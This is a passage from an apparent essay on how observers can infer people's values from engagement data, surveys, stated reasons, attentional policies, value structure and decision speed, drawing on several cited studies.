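A party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips might refill it to please him, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it probably would have pleased him. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a model in which a website's operators want only to please its users, but judge how pleased users are by how long they stay.

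Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each post, there is a probability p that the impulsive side simply goes on to the next one. Otherwise the considered side decides. It gets an average value of v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. Reading a post also uses up time that would be worth W elsewhere. On average, the considered side wants 1/(1 − q) posts, and the impulsive side then adds another p/(1 − p), which bring no value but still take time. This gives

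average posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The considered side knows all this before opening the site, and stays away if the net value would be negative. Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the site gradually makes its posts harder to stop reading.

| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Average posts read | Average net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
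| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The website's operators see use rise from 5 posts to 14 and believe the site is doing well. Then the user suddenly quits. If they had instead made the posts interesting for longer, by raising q to 8/9 while p stayed at 0, she would also have read 9 posts on average, but with a net value of 18 instead of 6. The average length of a visit is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

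More impulse isn't always worse, because the posts that are hardest to stop reading may also be the most enjoyable. If v equals 3 + p, the user is best off when p is about 0.55. A website that maximised use would raise p to about 0.94, where she gets nothing from her visits. Use and value can also diverge without any impulse. A single instructional video worth 11 to the user gives her a net value of 10. A series that teaches her the same thing in an average of five videos, each worth 2, takes more of her time but gives her a net value of only 5.

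Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small number of surveys to learn how to interpret the much larger record of behaviour. The website could ask people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. As visits get longer, satisfaction eventually rises if p is smaller than q and falls if p is larger. For example, if q is 0.8 and p is 0.9, satisfaction would rise up to about nine posts and then decline. The website could also ask people how many posts they had wanted to read and compare their answers with how many they did read.

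Surveys of this kind help an observer separate values from mistakes only if he assumes that the considered side is right about what the person wants. Kleinberg and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. The considered side closely resembles the rational inner agent whose existence Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubted. A man who enjoys an hour of silly videos and disapproves of it afterwards may have two conflicting values, but Kleinberg and colleagues' model counts only one of them.

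### Likes, reposts and replies

An observer could find out which kinds of behaviour agree with what people say, rather than distrust all behaviour equally. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in late 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about each of the 19 values on Schwartz's revised list. A language model trained on human judgements identified which values the posts in their feeds expressed.

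People's stated values had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted. Reposts agreed best with stated values, with correlations of 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans. Likes came next at 0.25 and 0.22, and replies had correlations of only −0.07 and 0.06. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so replies could explain much of the mismatch. However, only 149 participants supplied usable data on their reactions, and Epstein and colleagues say an experiment is needed to test this explanation.

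A reply that disagrees with a post needn't be impulsive or mistaken. A woman may reply to a post that is hostile to refugees because she cares about them. Her reply then fits her values, and the error comes from describing her options as if arguing with a post and enjoying it were the same act. Asking about her values reveals the problem, but asking why she replied would identify it more directly.

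### Asking for reasons

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, propose inferring people's values from their justifications as well as their actions. They separate three tasks: *identification* of the values that matter in a particular situation, *estimation* of how each person ranks them, and *aggregation* of the individual rankings into one for the group.

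Separating identification from estimation would have helped the observer who recorded a promise as generosity. If he had asked the woman in January why she gave 30 dollars, she might have told him about her mother, and he could have added promises to the list two months before her pay rise exposed the mistake. To learn how much she would give up to keep the promise, he would still need to see her choose or ask her about specific trade-offs.

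Reasons therefore help most with values missing from the observer's list. They help less when the observer and the person he is watching use the same word differently, unless he asks what she means. Reasons can also give him a category that is too general. Liscio and colleagues point out that someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic, so they prefer lists of values specific to the decision at hand.

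In one example, Amber takes part in an online debate about COVID-19 rules. A program infers her ranking of values from her votes and comments, and the result differs noticeably from the group's ranking. Her inferred ranking may be wrong because the list of values left out something she cares about, or because the program misinterpreted what she did. If she denies that she differs from the group, the program may have combined everyone's rankings incorrectly. A software assistant asks her about specific votes and shows her the values it found in her arguments, so that she can correct the step that went wrong.

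Liscio and colleagues have not tested this proposal as a whole, and it assumes that Amber's corrections are sincere. They warn that people may misreport their values to influence the result. Some ways of combining rankings give special weight to the person furthest from the consensus, so a single false report could change the outcome. Liscio and colleagues also expect people to become aware of their values by reflecting and debating. If Amber had no settled ranking before the assistant questioned her, its questions may affect the ranking they are supposed to uncover, much as the suggested amount on the charity's form affected the woman's gift.

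### Asking what a person was looking for

A person often decides what to look for before she knows what her options are. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) gives the example of a man who makes a witty remark to his colleagues. He chose it over his second-best joke and over silence, but he had these options only because he was already looking for witty things to say. Edelman calls this kind of looking an *attentional policy* and argues that it reveals more about the man than his choice of joke does.

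Edelman would look for attentional policies by asking what a person pays attention to in situations she often meets, then checking her answers with further questions. Someone who really tries to be open about her feelings should remember recent chances to do so, including some she didn't take. She should also know when the policy doesn't apply, such as when a stranger asks for directions. The interviewer also has to ask what she means by "honesty", since it might mean showing what she feels about each subject or correcting any false impression her words could give.

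This kind of interview can uncover categories missing from a record of choices and show which options a person considered. If the woman who picked a malaria charity from a page of forty says she was looking for a children's charity and read about three of the forty, the observer learns that she preferred her choice to two others, but not how she would compare it with the remaining thirty-seven.

Edelman counts an attentional policy as a value only if it is *constitutive*, meaning that the person sees it as part of living well or of having good relationships, as when someone decides to be more honest with her friends. Other policies are *instrumental*, such as watching the road while driving in order not to crash. To tell the two apart, he would ask whether the person would be happy for a clone to take over the task. Most people would let a clone watch the road for them but would not let it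 confide in their friends for them.

The test is clever, but it excludes too much. Someone who wants to end malaria would gladly leave the work to a clone or anyone else who could do it. Her concern could still guide many of her decisions, so it is a value in the sense used here. Edelman deliberately sets aside causes and visions of a better society, so his interviews would find only some of the things people care about.

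Edelman's example of Janet raises a similar difficulty. She takes a miserable job because she sees no other way to feed her children, and she also believes in taking responsibility for her family. If she had considered many ways of taking responsibility, Edelman would count the job as an expression of that value. If she had desperately sought any job that would feed them, he would treat the choice mainly as a sign of a bad situation. He is right that she doesn't value the job for itself, and that an employer shouldn't take her acceptance as praise. But a desperate search for work is strong evidence that she cares about her children.

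Edelman admits that the interviews require people to be introspective and articulate, and that their answers are much harder to verify than purchases or votes. A person who can't explain why she helps her neighbours may value them as much as someone who can.

### Do people know their own reasons?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what produces their choices and work out plausible reasons afterwards. The experiment in which people explained choices they had never made, after an experimenter swapped the photographs, seems to support this. If Nisbett and Wilson are right about most choices, an observer who asks for reasons would mainly learn what people believe about themselves.

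Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people know what influenced their choices. In three of their studies, participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. Participants then reported how much weight they gave each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the participants' choices.

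The correlations for individual people averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies with homes and 0.57 in the one with films. Many people had paid attention to only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People knew less about whether they had used common shortcuts.

Morris and colleagues tested whether participants were working out the weights from their own behaviour, as an outsider would. They showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for guessing the weights correctly. These observers were less accurate than the participants, who apparently knew something about their decisions that the choices didn't show.

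This result supports the use of interviews, but only under favourable conditions. The experiment listed the attributes for everyone, so it didn't test whether people can name a reason that nobody has suggested. It also measured the accuracy of people's reports by how well the reports matched their choices. It therefore can't show that a report is right when it conflicts with the choices, or when two sets of values fit the choices equally well, which is when an observer most needs the report. The experiment with swapped photographs involved quick choices between strangers' faces, so the two results could both be right about different kinds of choice.

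Even people who know their reasons may not reveal them, especially if those reasons are embarrassing. A woman who gives to a children's charity for her reputation has a motive to say that she cares about the children. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that she gives for the children or for her reputation. If 95 percent of people who give for the children say they care about them, and 90 percent of those who give for their reputation say the same, her saying so raises the probability that she gives for the children from 50 percent to only 51 percent. If a confidential survey reduced the 90 percent to 50 percent, the same answer would raise the probability to 66 percent.

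### Inferring values from other values

Neither choices nor interviews can cover everything a person cares about. De Font-Reaulx argues that an observer can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour, because human values have a rational structure in which people value many things because they expect them to lead to other things they value. For example, he has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows him slightly could guess from his wish to stay healthy that he wouldn't want one there.

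De Font-Reaulx's main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. According to him, the value of an outcome to a person is its value for its own sake plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her chance of catching it from 30 percent to 10 percent. Her expected loss from flu falls from 3 to 1, a gain of 2. If the injection itself is worth −0.5 to her, vaccination is worth 1.5 overall.

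A utility function that records only the 1.5 correctly describes Miriam's present choice. But if she learns that she is already immune, the vaccine's value drops to −0.5 and she will refuse it. An observer who knows why she wanted the vaccine can predict this, and can also infer that she would want other protection against the flu. De Font-Reaulx objects that utility functions omit this information, and that inverse reinforcement learning may wrongly assign intrinsic reward to something a person wants as a means to an end.

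An observer can also fill the gaps by looking at what similar people like, as music services do. De Font-Reaulx thinks this works poorly when a person's circumstances are unusual, and can't work for a kind of catastrophe that nobody has experienced. But an observer who knows that people want to stay alive can predict, without earlier examples, that they would want to avoid such a catastrophe.

The inference helps an observer predict choices he hasn't seen from those he has, but he must assume that the person's values fit together sensibly and that he knows what she believes. If Miriam thinks the vaccine reduces her risk by 20 percentage points, getting the injection shows only that flu is worse than −2.5 for her. If she thinks it reduces the risk by 1 point, flu must be worse than −50, or she must have some other reason, such as an employer who requires it. As with the wet and dry years,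 different combinations of beliefs and values can still explain the same choice.

The method can extend a list of basic values to many new situations, but the observer also has to find those basic values in some other way. The scorpion is an easy case because health explains a great deal and nearly everyone wants it. But nobody could have inferred the woman's promise to her mother from her wish to be healthy, or the man's concern for his grandfather's ghost from his liking for rice.

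de Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do about values that rest on false beliefs. If a man wants to smoke only because he thinks it is harmless, a helper could give him cigarettes or act on what he would want if he knew the facts. An observer who knows the structure of the man's values can see that these differ. Deciding which to act on requires a further judgement about what it means to help him.

### How long a choice takes

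Researchers can also record how someone reaches a decision. The simplest such *process data* is the time it takes. If two students both choose to keep 9 dollars instead of 5, but one chooses instantly and the other hesitates for ten seconds, most people would guess that the second was closer to choosing differently, even though their recorded choices are the same.

The *drift diffusion model* turns this guess into a calculation. It assumes that evidence for one option or the other builds up over time, with some randomness, until it reaches a boundary and the person chooses. The evidence builds up faster when the options differ more in value. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* applies the model to people who divide points between themselves and someone else. It describes each person by an ideal amount P to keep, and gives an option that lets her keep x a value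 of

s(x) = 1 − (x − P)².

Its calculation uses the response times without the choices. Someone whose ideal is to keep 0.5 of the total should decide slowly between keeping 0.3 and keeping 0.7, because both are equally far from her ideal, and faster between 0.5 and 0.9. Someone whose ideal is 0.7 should show the opposite pattern. An observer can therefore use slow decisions to identify where a person is nearly indifferent and, with enough different menus, infer her ideal share without learning what she chose. The study found that human observers can also make such inferences from speed.

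When a person always picks the same option, an observer can learn something about how strongly she prefers it from how quickly she chooses. Without knowing her speed, he would need risky choices or occasional slips to learn this. But he has to assume that he knows why she was slow. *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice* explains that the drift diffusion model has separate terms for how fast evidence builds up, how much of it a person requires, any initial leaning towards one option, and the time she needs to see the options and press a button. A cautious person, who requires more evidence, may be slow even when her preference is strong. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, add that people also take longer when they are uncertain how much the options are worth to them. A person might hesitate between two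 charities because she likes them equally, or because she knows little about either.

Fast choices are ambiguous too. Suppose a man opens an angry political post as soon as he sees it. In the drift diffusion model, his speed suggests that he strongly prefers reading it to scrolling past. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a fast reaction comes from his impulsive side and may have nothing to do with what he wants on reflection. Timing him more precisely wouldn't settle whether his quick reactions express his values, because both models can account for a fast choice.
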